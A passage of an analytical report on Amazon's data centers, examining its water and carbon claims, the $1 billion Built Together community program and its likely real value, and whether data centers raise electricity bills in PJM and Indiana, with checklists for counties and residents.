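| Data centers' share of industrial water use | About 0.5%, in the US | Less than 0.5%, worldwide | Different areas |

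The 20% and 52% figures for the improvement in WUE are the better ones to quote because they match Amazon's own yearly table to within rounding. Someone probably calculated the Georgia percentages from an earlier or different figure and never corrected them. None of these slips is serious, but Amazon made them and will also compile the annual report, which is a good reason to ask for outside checks.

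### Garman's comparisons

Garman said golf courses use about 200 times as much water as Amazon. The Executive Brief's *Amazon says AI data centers used 2.5B gallons in 2025* supports this, putting US golf courses at 531 billion gallons a year, or 212 times Amazon's total. The comparison slightly understates the gap, because it counts only US golf courses but Amazon's data centers worldwide. In June, *Amazon says its data centers consume only 0.075% of the water Americans* (Morales, 2026) reported an earlier claim that Amazon uses 0.075% as much water as Americans put on lawns and gardens. That claim is also consistent with the usual estimate of lawn water use.

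The comparison also holds fairly well at a local scale. The United States has around 16,000 golf courses, so the average one uses about 33 million gallons of water a year. All of AWS's data centers in Northern Virginia together used about as much as eight average courses. Residents there have less reason to worry about the yearly total than the headlines suggest, but that total doesn't show how much water the data centers used on peak days or whether they used drinkable water.

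The claim that data centers account for about 0.5% of US industrial water use is harder to judge. Garman compares data centers' "consumption" with industry's "use". If "consumption" excludes water returned after use and "use" includes it, the percentage is too low. Counting only "direct" consumption has a larger effect, because it leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity.

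Most of the water that data centers consume is used to generate their electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated in 2024 that the country's data centers consumed about 66 billion liters directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion through their electricity. The electricity figure averages about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour and includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Amazon's direct use is 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Even if its electricity needed only a tenth as much water as the laboratory's average, the power plants would still consume several times as much as its cooling systems.

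Other industries use electricity too, so multiplying Garman's 0.5% by about twelve would not correct it. The power plant's water may not come from the host county, since the plant may be 200 miles away. Its water use becomes a local matter when a utility builds a plant nearby to serve the data center.

Garman also said that a typical data center uses about 170,000 gallons of water a day and that the common figure of five million is false. He is right that five million is not typical, but people who cite it carefully give it as a maximum for very large sites. By the heat calculation above, a campus of about 540 megawatts could reach it on an extreme day.

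His own figure of 170,000 gallons a day per data center probably describes large facilities. At that rate, only about 280 data centers would account for all the direct consumption in the laboratory's estimate, and the country has thousands. The figure is also 13 times Amazon's average, although Amazon claims to be only seven times as efficient. Either Amazon's buildings do about half as much computing as the "typical" one, or the two averages measure different things.

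### What the carbon-free share might mean

Amazon says it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year running. It calculates this percentage by adding the output of renewable projects it has supported to the renewable power already on the grids where it operates, then dividing the total by its worldwide electricity use. The power doesn't have to reach a data center or be available when the data center needs it.

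Suppose a data center uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day. A solar farm that makes 240 megawatt-hours in ten hours of daylight covers 100% of that use if the totals are compared by day or by year. If they are compared hour by hour, it covers only ten hours out of 24, or 42%, and other plants supply the rest. Amazon hasn't said which method it will use for the carbon-free share. Without the method, a figure near 100% in the first report won't show which plants actually supplied the power.

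In November Amazon added a target to cut the emissions from each unit of electricity it uses by 65% from the 2019 level by 2030 (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). Because this is another ratio, Amazon could meet the target exactly and still emit more from electricity than it did in 2019, if its electricity use grows to more than 2.9 times the 2019 level. Hurst presents it as an advantage that the measure shows progress "however much we grow". Hale reported that Amazon's total carbon footprint rose 16% in 2025.

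### What the law requires

No general federal law requires US data centers to publish their energy or water use. Many states require large users to report water they take directly from a river or aquifer, but most data centers buy water from a local utility, which reports only its own total. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use to their suppliers.

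The European Union requires much more. Under rules from 2024, any data center whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report every year to an EU database, with exceptions for uses such as defense. Operators report how much energy and water the site used, how much of the water was drinking water, how much of the energy was renewable, and how much waste heat they reused. The European Commission calculates PUE and WUE from these reports. It publishes totals and averages but keeps each site's figures confidential, so residents can't look up a data center near them.

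The European rules still help American officials. Amazon runs large data centers in several EU countries, so it already has to compile these figures for each site, and it can't easily argue that doing the same for a county in Ohio would be impractical.

### Figures a county should ask for

A global report won't answer a county's questions, whatever its quality. The county should ask for these figures before it votes, for the whole campus at full size, and should write the limits into the water or development agreement:

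1. The most water the site will take in one day and in one hour, and the outdoor temperature that estimate assumes.
2. Expected water use in each month of a normal year and of a hot, dry one.
3. How much of the water will be fit to drink, how much will be treated wastewater, and when any pipe for the treated water will be ready. Only 26 of Amazon's data centers used reclaimed water in 2025, about one in 20, though it has contracts to supply 130.
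4. How much will evaporate and how much will go to the sewer. The treatment plant has to handle the second amount, and it may be saltier than ordinary wastewater.
5. The highest electrical demand in megawatts, on the same hot day as the water estimate, and the expected use over a year.
6. PUE and WUE for this site, by month, with the totals behind them.
7. Whether the figures include buildings that Amazon leases or that another company operates.
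8. The replenishment projects in the county's own river basin, with the volume each delivered last year and whether someone metered it or modeled it.

After the data center opens, the county can check the water figures against the utility's meters. It can also ask for the share of water from non-potable sources and the share of hours when the site needs cooling water. Amazon endorsed both measures in its letter to Texas.

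## Where the $1 billion goes and how large it is

Built Together is the only part of the October announcement with a dollar total, and the individual amounts Amazon has given add up to only about a fifth of it. Most of the targets below come from *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

| Part | Amazon's target | Price Amazon has given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community college | Pay the costs left after financial aid, for an estimated 300,000 students over five years | More than $100 million, for college endowments |
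| Trades training | Open 16 more training centers, and train up to 100,000 workers a year by the end of 2028 | About $100 million |
| Energy efficiency | Upgrade more than 30,000 homes and more than 300 schools and community buildings | None |
| Water | Pay for local water projects | None for the program as a whole |
| Local grants | Help with roads, parks, fire equipment, affordable housing and food assistance | None |

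### Who can get the money and who decides

The money is for counties that host Amazon's data centers, but living in one doesn't always make someone eligible. The college program covers only certain certificates and associate degrees, in fields such as heating and air conditioning, fiber optics and IT. In Virginia, Amazon also lists healthcare, education, public safety and advanced manufacturing. The state has 23 community colleges that serve about 205,000 students a year, according to Augusta Free Press, but only the eight near Amazon's data centers take part.

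In Virginia, Amazon pays for equipment such as steel-toed boots for a construction course and scrubs for a nursing program. It says the aim is a good job close to home, whether or not that job is in a data center.

Local officials and community groups are supposed to help direct the flexible grants. Osmonbekov reported that Garman described this as "letting communities decide". But Garman had just written that "we will identify the highest-impact investments" by working with county officials and trusted organizations, which sounds more like Amazon deciding after consulting them. A county can check by asking who has the final vote on a grant and whether a group that opposed the data center could receive one.

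The officials who direct the grants may also vote on Amazon's next rezoning. Even if everyone behaves well, a new fire truck can look like payment for a vote. A county could reduce this problem by giving the grant decisions to people who have no say over zoning.

Garman promised annual funding with "transparent reporting on outcomes". Only the training centers have their own deadline. Amazon's Virginia announcement gives no date for the first payment to a student.

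### What an endowment can pay a student

A college invests an endowment and spends only a small share each year so the fund lasts. At a payout rate of 5%, $100 million yields $5 million a year. If Amazon's 300,000 students were spread evenly over five years, there would be 60,000 a year, and each would get $83. Even if the colleges spent the whole $100 million in five years, each student would get only $333.

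It is unclear whether 300,000 is a forecast of how many people will receive money. Osmonbekov reported that this many students "could gain access", which might include anyone eligible to apply. The EDU Ledger's *Amazon’s Free-College Pledge Comes Amid Data Center Backlash* (2026) described a plan to connect more than 300,000 residents with free degrees and credentials, which sounds more like a promise.

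The cost after aid varies a lot between students. Community college tuition averages roughly $4,000 a year nationally, and the largest federal Pell grant is over $7,000, so the poorest students may owe nothing for tuition and need help only with books and equipment. A student whose family earns slightly too much for a grant may owe the full amount.

An older Virginia scholarship gives a rough idea of what short courses cost. The Truist Foundation gave $100,000 to help 100 to 150 students earn job credentials, according to Augusta Free Press' *Truist Foundation Partners with Virginia’s Community Colleges to close equity gaps*. That is about $670 to $1,000 each. If Amazon's students needed $1,000 each, the endowment's $5 million a year would pay for 5,000 students, or 25,000 over five years, which is about 8% of the 300,000.

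Amazon would need $300 million to help all 300,000 at that rate. So either it will spend well beyond the endowments or most of the 300,000 will never receive a payment.

The Virginia gift looks more generous per student. Amazon is giving "tens of millions of dollars" to the Virginia Foundation for Community College Education, and says tens of thousands of Virginians will be able to earn a degree or credential. This also suggests about $1,000 each, though both phrases are vague enough to allow a few hundred dollars or several thousand. Virginia's G3 program already pays the remaining tuition of many low- and middle-income students in similar fields, so Amazon's money should go further there than in a state without such a program. But it also means that part of the "free college" existed before Amazon's gift.

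Residents should ask the foundation whether Amazon's gift is an endowment. An endowment can keep helping students long after Built Together ends in 2031, but at a 5% payout, only about a quarter of the money would reach them in the first five years. Amazon could still count the full gift toward the $1 billion on the day it made the transfer.

### What the other parts might cost

The 16 training centers would cost about $100 million, or roughly $6 million each. Training 100,000 people a year would be more impressive if the courses were long. The training Amazon promised in Pennsylvania in 2025 included two-day workshops on joining fiber-optic cables. A center can put thousands of people through a two-day workshop, whereas an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. A county should ask how many people will finish a course long enough to raise their pay.

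Amazon also needs these workers, since the centers prepare people for jobs with the company and its construction partners. The training is still useful elsewhere. When Virginia's community colleges won a $5 million federal grant for data center construction training, Augusta Free Press quoted Randy Stamper, a college system official, as saying that workers' skills "will travel to other similar projects".

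The cost of the home upgrades could vary even more. An upgrade might be a thermostat and some LED bulbs for $200, in which case reaching the target of 30,000 homes would cost $6 million. Insulation, sealing and a new furnace might cost $8,000 a home, roughly the average that the federal weatherization program allows, which would bring the total to $240 million.

Water projects can be cheap. In Somervell County, Texas, Amazon is investing about $3.75 million in a project that it expects to return more than 330 million gallons a year to the Brazos River basin. At that price, projects returning 2.5 billion gallons a year, as much as Amazon's data centers withdrew worldwide in 2025, would cost about $28 million. Amazon may also count such projects toward its "water positive" goal, so the same project could count toward both that goal and the $1 billion commitment.

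The county funds that Amazon announced before October are smaller still:

- Amazon put $150,000 into a fund for Richmond County, North Carolina, in June 2025, with grants of up to $10,000.
- Amazon gave $163,000 to 17 groups in Frederick County, Maryland, in September 2026.
- In Wharton County, Texas, it made an initial commitment of $200,000.

If Amazon gave $200,000 a year to each of 100 counties, it would spend $100 million in five years. The flexible grants will have to be much larger than $200,000 a year to pay for roads or affordable housing.

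At low prices for homes and buildings, Amazon could meet every numerical target in the program for less than $300 million. At the higher price for homes and $1,000 per student, the colleges, training centers, homes and water projects would cost about $670 million, leaving $330 million for schools, community buildings and local grants. The $1 billion total is therefore believable, but meeting the targets wouldn't prove that Amazon had spent it.

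### Whether the money is new

Amazon says it spent more than $1 billion over the previous three years in communities with a large data center presence, ABC News reported. That is about $333 million a year, compared with an average of $200 million a year under Built Together.

TechSpot reported that the new money comes on top of Amazon's existing efforts. If those efforts continue at the same pace, the total should rise to about $533 million a year. If Built Together replaces them, communities will get 40% less than before. To show which is happening, Amazon would have to publicly list what made up the earlier billion and keep reporting that spending separately.

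The earlier figure may include construction that Amazon needed for its own business. Before October, Amazon announced a $480 million project with Spotsylvania County, Virginia, to upgrade a wastewater plant and lay more than 20 miles of pipe. The treated water will cool Amazon's data centers. The county also benefits, because it will own the system and can sell water to other businesses. Amazon says residents won't pay for the project through their water bills. One more project of that size would use nearly half of the Built Together money.

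Amazon's wording allows it to count such things. In November it called Built Together a "community investment framework", which could easily include programs Amazon was already running. For example, Amazon had been training people in Virginia for years. Zitz, writing for Germanna Community College, reported on a graduating class of 20 students whom Amazon had selected and paid. The same eight Virginia colleges had also shared the federal construction-training grant.

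The Virginia scholarships seem to add something, because they are open to students whom Amazon hasn't selected and cover costs that other aid leaves unpaid. The small county grants and the water projects look much more like Amazon's earlier giving. The $1 billion is probably a mix of new money and old giving under a new name, but Amazon has not provided enough detail to show how much is new.

A county should also check that it will get cash. Fortune reported that Amazon once pledged $100 million over five years to education organizations and paid it in credits for AWS cloud services. Credits are useful to a group that builds learning software, but a fire department can't buy a truck with them. They also probably cost Amazon less than their face value.

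### A drop in the bucket?

The environmental group Stand.earth called the fund "a drop in the bucket", and it is small compared with Amazon's capital spending. The program averages $200 million a year, about 0.09% of the $220 billion in capital spending Amazon plans for 2026. At that rate of capital spending, Amazon spends the equivalent of the program's entire five-year budget every 40 hours. The program's share will fall if capital spending rises in 2027, as Amazon expects, and the program doesn't grow.

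Amazon paid $427 million for George Washington University's campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, according to *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026). That single purchase exceeds two years of Built Together spending.

Other companies have made their own offers, though the categories don't match well. Osmonbekov noted that Meta says it has invested more than $550 million in water and wastewater infrastructure in its data center communities. In Virginia, Google announced $50 million for workforce training and $15 million for an energy fund, according to WTVR's *Google announces $50M workforce initiative and $15M energy fund in Virginia*. Amazon's "tens of millions" for Virginia's colleges may be no larger than Google's workforce training money, even though Amazon has been building data centers in the state for 20 years.

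Amazon tells critics of the amount that how the money is used matters more. "The dollars aren't the story," Afrika Alsup, a regional community engagement manager at Amazon, told grant recipients in Missouri. "The story is what you'll do with them." A county treasurer has more reason than a donor to care about the amount.

The recipients are more positive. David Doré, the chancellor of Virginia's community colleges, called Amazon's gift an "industry-leading investment" that removes a barrier for students. In Louisa County, Virginia, Amazon paid for rooftop solar panels for a group that runs a food pantry. Amazon expects the panels to save the group about $1,000 a month, which the group estimates could provide nearly 48,000 meals a year. Both organizations received Amazon's money, so their praise is weak evidence of whether the program is large enough. But the costs they describe are real,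 and $1,000 a month matters a lot to a food pantry.

Funding community programs hasn't made data centers popular so far. In March, only 35% of Virginians said they would be comfortable with a new one, according to a poll that Osmonbekov cited, even though Amazon had been funding such programs there for years. Many other companies also build data centers in Virginia, so the poll doesn't show how well Amazon's grants worked, but it suggests that more grants may not win many people over.

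### Whether capital spending is the right comparison

Capital spending shows what Amazon can afford but is a poor guide to what it owes a particular county. Much of the $220 billion buys chips, so if chip prices doubled, Built Together would look less generous by comparison, although nothing would have changed for a family living next to a data center.

Local costs are a better place to start. Construction trucks wear out roads, a large site may require new fire equipment, and a utility may need bigger pipes. A county can estimate these costs and subtract what Amazon will pay in taxes and fees. Amazon should cover any shortfall through a binding agreement. If the county has to use a Built Together grant to repair a road that Amazon's trucks damaged, the grant only compensates the county for that damage.

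After that, the county can compare the grants with its needs. Montgomery County, Missouri, has about 11,000 people, so Amazon's $150,000 in grants there in October came to about $13 per resident. But *Amazon commits multibillion-dollar Missouri data center, 400 jobs and infrastructure upgrades*, an online summary of the project, reports that Amazon had already committed more than $7 million to local initiatives, including $3 million for emergency services. That is more than $600 per resident, a large sum for a small county, though Amazon's capital spending reaches $7 million about every 17 minutes.

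County averages can still hide who benefits. Noise and construction traffic mostly affect people who live near the site, but a scholarship may go to someone 30 miles away, and retired neighbors may not want a certificate in fiber optics. Few of the announced programs target the nearest neighbors, so a county that wants to help them should ask for specific measures, such as soundproofing their houses.

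Stand.earth is right that the fund costs Amazon little, but a small share of Amazon's budget can still be a large sum for a rural county. The comparison with capital spending is most useful in negotiations because it shows that Amazon could afford to pay much more.

### What Amazon has given since October

Amazon's larger announcements for data center communities since 2 October include these:

| Place | Purpose | Amount | Does Amazon call it Built Together? |
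| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight Virginia community colleges | Costs left after financial aid | "Tens of millions of dollars" | Yes |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | About 25 acres for an arts center and a sports facility | Land worth about $65 million | Unclear |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Affordable housing | $5 million | Unclear |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | Grants to 16 local organizations | $150,000 | No, "broader investment" in the state |
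| Somervell County, Texas | Education and job training | Not stated | Yes |

Amazon also plans a community fund in Somervell County "in the near future", but hasn't said how large it will be.

The Loudoun gift came out of a dispute over the university campus, where Amazon had applied to build data centers and county officials objected. On 21 October, Hong reported that Amazon had agreed to withdraw its plan, give up legal action to pursue data centers on the site, donate the 25 acres and contribute the $5 million. The county will work with Amazon to rezone the rest of the land for mixed use, mainly housing. Phyllis Randall, who chairs the county board, expects the rezoning to take about a year.

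Joshua Weissman, an AWS vice president, told Hong that Loudoun would also be "a focus" for Built Together, with tuition assistance and money for local projects. His wording suggests that the land and housing money are separate from the $1 billion, but Amazon could still count them toward it. If it does, this one settlement would make up 7% of the total. The county should get a written answer before treating them as separate contributions.

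Loudoun did far better than Montgomery County did from its community fund, probably in large part because Loudoun had more bargaining power. Amazon wanted something from Loudoun's officials, who could make building on the campus slow and expensive. Loudoun also collects about $1.2 billion a year in taxes from all the companies' data centers there, more than Built Together will spend nationwide in five years. That income makes it easier for the county to refuse a project, which strengthens its position in negotiations. However, Amazon is donating land, so someone still has to pay for the arts center and the sports facility.

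### How to follow the money in one county

A resident or reporter can use a spreadsheet and some phone calls to check Amazon's giving in a county. This is easier if they start before the new grants arrive.

1. *Record what Amazon gave before.* List its gifts and promises in the county from October 2023 to October 2026, and add up each year. Old press releases and the minutes of county and school board meetings are good places to look. In Montgomery County, the list would include the $7 million in commitments and an irrigation project that Amazon expected to save 100 million gallons of water a year.

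2. *List each new grant.* Note the date, the amount, the purpose, and whether Amazon calls it Built Together. Write down whether it is cash, land, equipment or cloud credits, and whether Amazon has paid it or only announced it. A five-year promise of $500,000 should go in as $100,000 a year.

3. *Look for money that belongs elsewhere.* Amazon has other programs with similar names and purposes. In November, Cape Fear Community College in North Carolina became a partner in Amazon's Career Choice, according to WWAY's *Cape Fear Community College partners with Amazon to offer education benefits* (2026). Career Choice pays for courses for Amazon's own hourly employees, so it is a staff benefit rather than a gift to the county. Anything that a permit or contract already requires Amazon to pay for should also go on a separate list.

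4. *Ask the recipients.* They can say how much arrived, when, and on what conditions. It is worth asking whether a grant replaced one they used to get from Amazon, and whether they agreed not to criticize the company. Montgomery County's 16 recipients got an average of $9,375 each, with a limit of $12,000, so a reporter could call all of them in a day or two. Public colleges, schools and county offices must usually answer records requests. A college's fundraising foundation may be a private nonprofit that doesn't have to, but its annual tax return, Form 990, is public and lists many of the larger grants it makes. Henrico Citizen's *Amazon pledges millions to cover in-demand career training at Virginia community colleges* uses the name "Amazon Built Together Virginia Fund", which is a useful search term.

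5. *Compare the yearly totals.* If Amazon gave a county $400,000 a year before October and gives $450,000 a year under Built Together, only $50,000 is additional, whatever the press release says. Large one-time projects can distort this comparison, so it helps to calculate the totals with and without them.

6. *Measure what changed.* For home upgrades, that means comparing energy bills before and after, with an adjustment for the weather. For training, it means counting the people who finished and found work in the field, since many more will have attended. For college aid, it means asking how many students received money, how much each got, and how many earned the credential. Virginia offers an unusually good comparison, because 15 of its community colleges are outside the program. If enrollment and completion in the same fields rise no faster at Amazon's eight colleges than at the others,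 the money is probably helping students who would have enrolled anyway. They would owe less, which is still worth something, but Amazon couldn't fairly claim to have sent them to college.

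## Whether Amazon's data centers raise electricity bills and pollution

Electricity prices affect more households near a data center than Amazon's grants do, because every household gets an electricity bill and most will never get a grant. Amazon's October promise covers what the company pays for power and grid improvements, but residents want to know whether their own bills will go up.

Amazon had made a similar promise on 4 March 2026, when it signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge to supply the power for its new data centers and pay for grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, unlike the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill that stalled in the Senate in September. When it signed, Amazon said its contracts with utilities keep households from paying its costs through minimum charges, financial guarantees and multi-year commitments.

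### How one customer changes everyone's bill

The most visible cost of a data center is the lines and substations that connect it. If the utility recovers that cost through its general rates, all its customers share it. But a data center also buys a lot of electricity, and part of its bill goes toward poles, wires and power plants that the utility already had. Spreading those fixed costs over more sales can lower other customers' rates.

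Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 5 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour before fuel. A data center then adds 2.5 million megawatt-hours of sales and $300 million a year in new costs. The effect on other customers depends on how regulators split the total of $800 million:

| | Everyone pays the same rate | Data center pays its added costs plus $50 million |
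| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center pays | $267 million | $350 million |
| Other customers pay | $533 million | $450 million |
| Their rate per megawatt-hour | $107 | $90 |
| Household using 10 megawatt-hours a year | Pays $67 more | Pays $100 less |

If the project had added only $150 million in costs, even the equal rate would have lowered bills. So a data center is much more likely to lower its neighbors' bills where the grid has spare capacity. The worst case is a data center that closes early or never opens. If the utility had already spent the money and had no claim on the company, the remaining customers would owe the full $800 million, and that household would pay $600 more a year.

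Data centers can also raise bills through the cost of fuel. When demand rises, grid operators turn to power plants that cost more to run, and the price of the last plant needed usually sets the price for everyone buying at that hour.

Capacity prices work in a similar way. Many grids pay power plants to be available when demand is highest, on top of paying for the electricity they produce. Suppose a grid buys 10,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, or $1 million a day. A data center then needs another 500 megawatts, and the price rises to $200. The data center pays $100,000 a day, the full market price of its capacity, but everyone else pays $2 million a day instead of $1 million. Amazon could fully keep its promise and its neighbors would still pay more.

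### The Indiana agreement

Amazon's best evidence that a data center can lower bills is its agreement with NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana, which covers 2.4 gigawatts of new data centers. NIPSCO's subsidiary GenCo will supply their power, and Amazon will pay fees to use the existing lines and cover the cost of any new plants, lines or equipment. Amazon and NIPSCO expect the agreement, which state regulators approved, to save NIPSCO's other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

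This deal resembles the second column of the table, and its structure is sound. The savings come to about $67 million a year. Split evenly among NIPSCO's roughly half a million electric customers, that would be about $11 a month each, but factories use much of the power, so households may get less. The $1 billion is a forecast by the two companies that benefit from the deal. It is calculated against what bills would have been without Amazon, so customers could receive every dollar and still see their bills rise for other reasons.

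Amazon also says GenCo will make the grid more reliable by adding up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, more than the data centers need. Most of the extra is probably the reserve that any large customer requires. PJM, the grid operator for a neighboring region, aims to have 20% more capacity than its expected peak. By that standard, 2.4 gigawatts of demand needs about 2.9 gigawatts of plants, which leaves a surplus of about 0.1 gigawatts.

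Amazon has similar deals elsewhere. It says that it covers all the costs of serving its new Louisiana campus, and that payments from Amazon and other large customers are funding a $300 million grid program in Mississippi. Indiana Michigan Power announced a rate cut in early 2026 and, according to Amazon, credited data center revenue for the cut.

### Garman's comparison of states

Garman called it a myth that data centers are responsible for "driving up all the energy rates". He wrote that among states with many data centers, costs rose in Illinois and New York, fell in Indiana and Mississippi, and grew more slowly than the national average in Texas.

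Garman's examples are enough to refute a claim that uses the word "all", but few serious critics make one. They are weak evidence on whether data centers raise bills, because gas prices, weather and state policy also differ between these places. Costs might have fallen further in Mississippi without data centers, or risen just as much in New York. The examples also leave out Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state.

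He gave no dates either. The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, calculated that household bills from the state's big utilities rose by about 17% in the year to July 2025. Indiana's costs may have fallen over some other period, but residents who remember that increase will find his example odd.

Looking at one state at a time can also miss price increases caused by data centers in other states. Northern Illinois belongs to the PJM grid, which runs from there to New Jersey and includes Virginia. A data center in Virginia can therefore raise the price of capacity in Chicago.

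### What the PJM monitor found

PJM, the largest grid in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It usually buys capacity in an auction about three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, checks whether PJM's markets are competitive.

The monitor estimates what an auction would have cost without data centers and compares that with the actual cost. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reported that, by this measure, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of July's auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion. The effect would have been larger without a price cap that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated. Utility Dive reported that the cap had reduced costs by $13.1 billion over two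 auctions.

These costs have already reached customers. From January through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour through capacity prices alone, which was 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more annually if its utility bought all its capacity at auction and passed on the full cost. Many utilities own plants or have long contracts, and Power Magazine noted that the auction price doesn't apply to that supply, so many households will pay less.

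The monitor counts planned data centers as well as those already running, and some of the planned ones will never open. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported that PJM had intended to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity in a special auction, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reported that in November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warned that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

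Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that technology companies cannot keep the White House pledge in PJM under its current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that don't, PJM would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts, so that data centers' demand no longer sets the price for homes. In the capacity example above, the data center would pay whatever price its own 500 megawatts required, and everyone else would keep paying $100.

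The monitor's figures cover every company's data centers. Amazon has many data centers in Virginia, so it is almost certainly responsible for some of the $29.4 billion, but it hasn't published its electricity use by region and nobody outside the company can calculate its share.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers

PJM's wholesale costs rose 76% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, mostly for reasons other than data centers. Some headlines blamed data centers for the whole increase, including Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026). That headline also confuses wholesale costs with customers' bills, which include the cost of local wires too.

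The cost per megawatt-hour rose by $58.75, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Energy made up $42.89 (73%) of the increase, and capacity only $14.21. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* (2026) reported that the monitor attributed the higher energy prices mainly to fuel costs, crowded transmission lines and generators using their market power when the grid was under stress.

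The monthly figures separate the winter spike from the lasting change:

| Cost per megawatt-hour | March 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | $39.66 | $157.01 | $40.39 |
| Capacity | $3.96 | $15.90 | $20.94 |
| Transmission | $20.30 | $17.38 | $21.23 |
| Total, with smaller items | $65.84 | $192.63 | $84.85 |

By March, energy prices had almost returned to their level of a year earlier. Capacity accounted for $16.98 of the remaining $19.01 increase, and the monitor finds the effect of data centers in capacity prices. The 76% headline figure therefore overstates the role of data centers in that quarter, but they account for a large part of what customers kept paying after the cold weather passed.

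The same figures only partly support Garman's claim that the old grid is mainly to blame. The cost of transmission in PJM rose only 5.3% in the first quarter, so customers weren't suddenly paying for a rebuilt grid. Garman has a better case on congestion, the extra cost when full lines keep cheap power from reaching customers. Congestion charges more than quadrupled, to about $2 billion for the quarter. But lines fill up partly because of new demand, and data centers are a big source of it.

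Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found stronger support for Amazon's side in 2025. They compared retail prices across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that growing electricity use tended to go with lower prices, as utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. But that period ended before capacity prices in PJM jumped from $4.16 per megawatt-hour in May 2025 to $18.12 in June, when a new auction price took effect. In a study Amazon commissioned, the consulting firm E3 also found that Amazon's data centers paid utilities more than it cost to serve them, but this doesn't rule out higher capacity prices for everyone else.

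Other researchers put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they mainly blame the auction's design. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy research, and the full method is behind a paywall.

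Even if they are right, data centers still share responsibility for the higher prices. A badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into a huge rise in price, but demand has to rise first. The $12 billion is an estimate of the effect of fixing the model, while the monitor's $29.4 billion is an estimate of the effect of removing the data centers, so the same dollar can be counted in both.

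PJM blamed a shortfall of about 6,500 megawatts in its 2027–28 auction on surging data center demand and supply-chain problems. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission gave a similar account in September 2026, when it published a study it had commissioned from Synapse Energy Economics. The commission said that large new customers, particularly data centers, had increased demand while old plants closed and new ones were slow to open. Data centers appear to have raised bills in PJM, though slow construction and perhaps PJM's own mistakes contributed. In Indiana, customers of a utility with a well-written contract may benefit overall.

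Federal regulators may change the rules for connecting large customers to the grid. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that grid operators sent their proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers in a single one-year review. Other operators proposed rules for data centers that bring their own capacity or can cut their use when the grid is short.

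### What to look for in a large-load tariff

A utility's large-load tariff, which sets its terms for very large customers, determines which column of the first table a county falls in. Sometimes the utility and the company negotiate a special contract instead, as NIPSCO and Amazon did, and the same terms matter there.

| Term | Protects other ratepayers | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | All the demand at one campus counts together | The company can split a campus into accounts below the threshold |
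| New lines and substations | The customer pays before construction starts | The utility pays, or refunds the customer later |
| Minimum payment | A high share of the contracted demand, every month | The bill depends only on electricity used |
| Length | Long enough to recover the cost of new plants | A 12-year contract for a plant that the utility will pay off over 30 |
| Exit fee | Covers the costs still unpaid | A few months' notice |
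| Security | Cash, or a guarantee from the parent company | A promise from a subsidiary with few assets |
| Capacity | The customer brings its own or pays for what it adds | The utility buys for everyone at one price |

The minimum payment matters most if the data center falls short of its plans. In the example above, it was to pay $350 million a year. An 80% minimum, like Indiana Michigan Power's, would guarantee $280 million of that. Other customers would then cover at most $20 million of the $300 million in added costs, which is a tolerable risk compared with covering all of it.

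Financial security matters because developers sometimes ask several utilities for power for the same project, then build it in only one place. PJM's staff suggested that large customers post security for the capacity they plan to buy, and that utilities ask whether a proposal duplicates one elsewhere, Utility Dive reported.

These documents are usually on the state commission's website. Searching for the utility's name with "large load" or "special contract" should find the case. The utility may have blacked out the price, but the state's consumer advocate can often see it. The advocate's testimony usually explains fairly plainly who would pay for what.

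Amazon says it has taken part in rate cases in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia to make sure it pays the full cost of its service. In Ohio, however, Amazon and other data center companies backed a rival to the settlement that regulators adopted in July 2025. The adopted settlement requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular clause, but residents of other states can ask Amazon whether it will accept Ohio's terms there.

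### The gas plant in Pecos County

Amazon can avoid most of these disputes by leaving the grid, as it plans to do in West Texas. A gas plant in Pecos County will power its campus at GW Ranch, a site of more than 8,000 acres about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton. The plant is far from the city of Pecos, which is in the next county and close to a similar Microsoft project.

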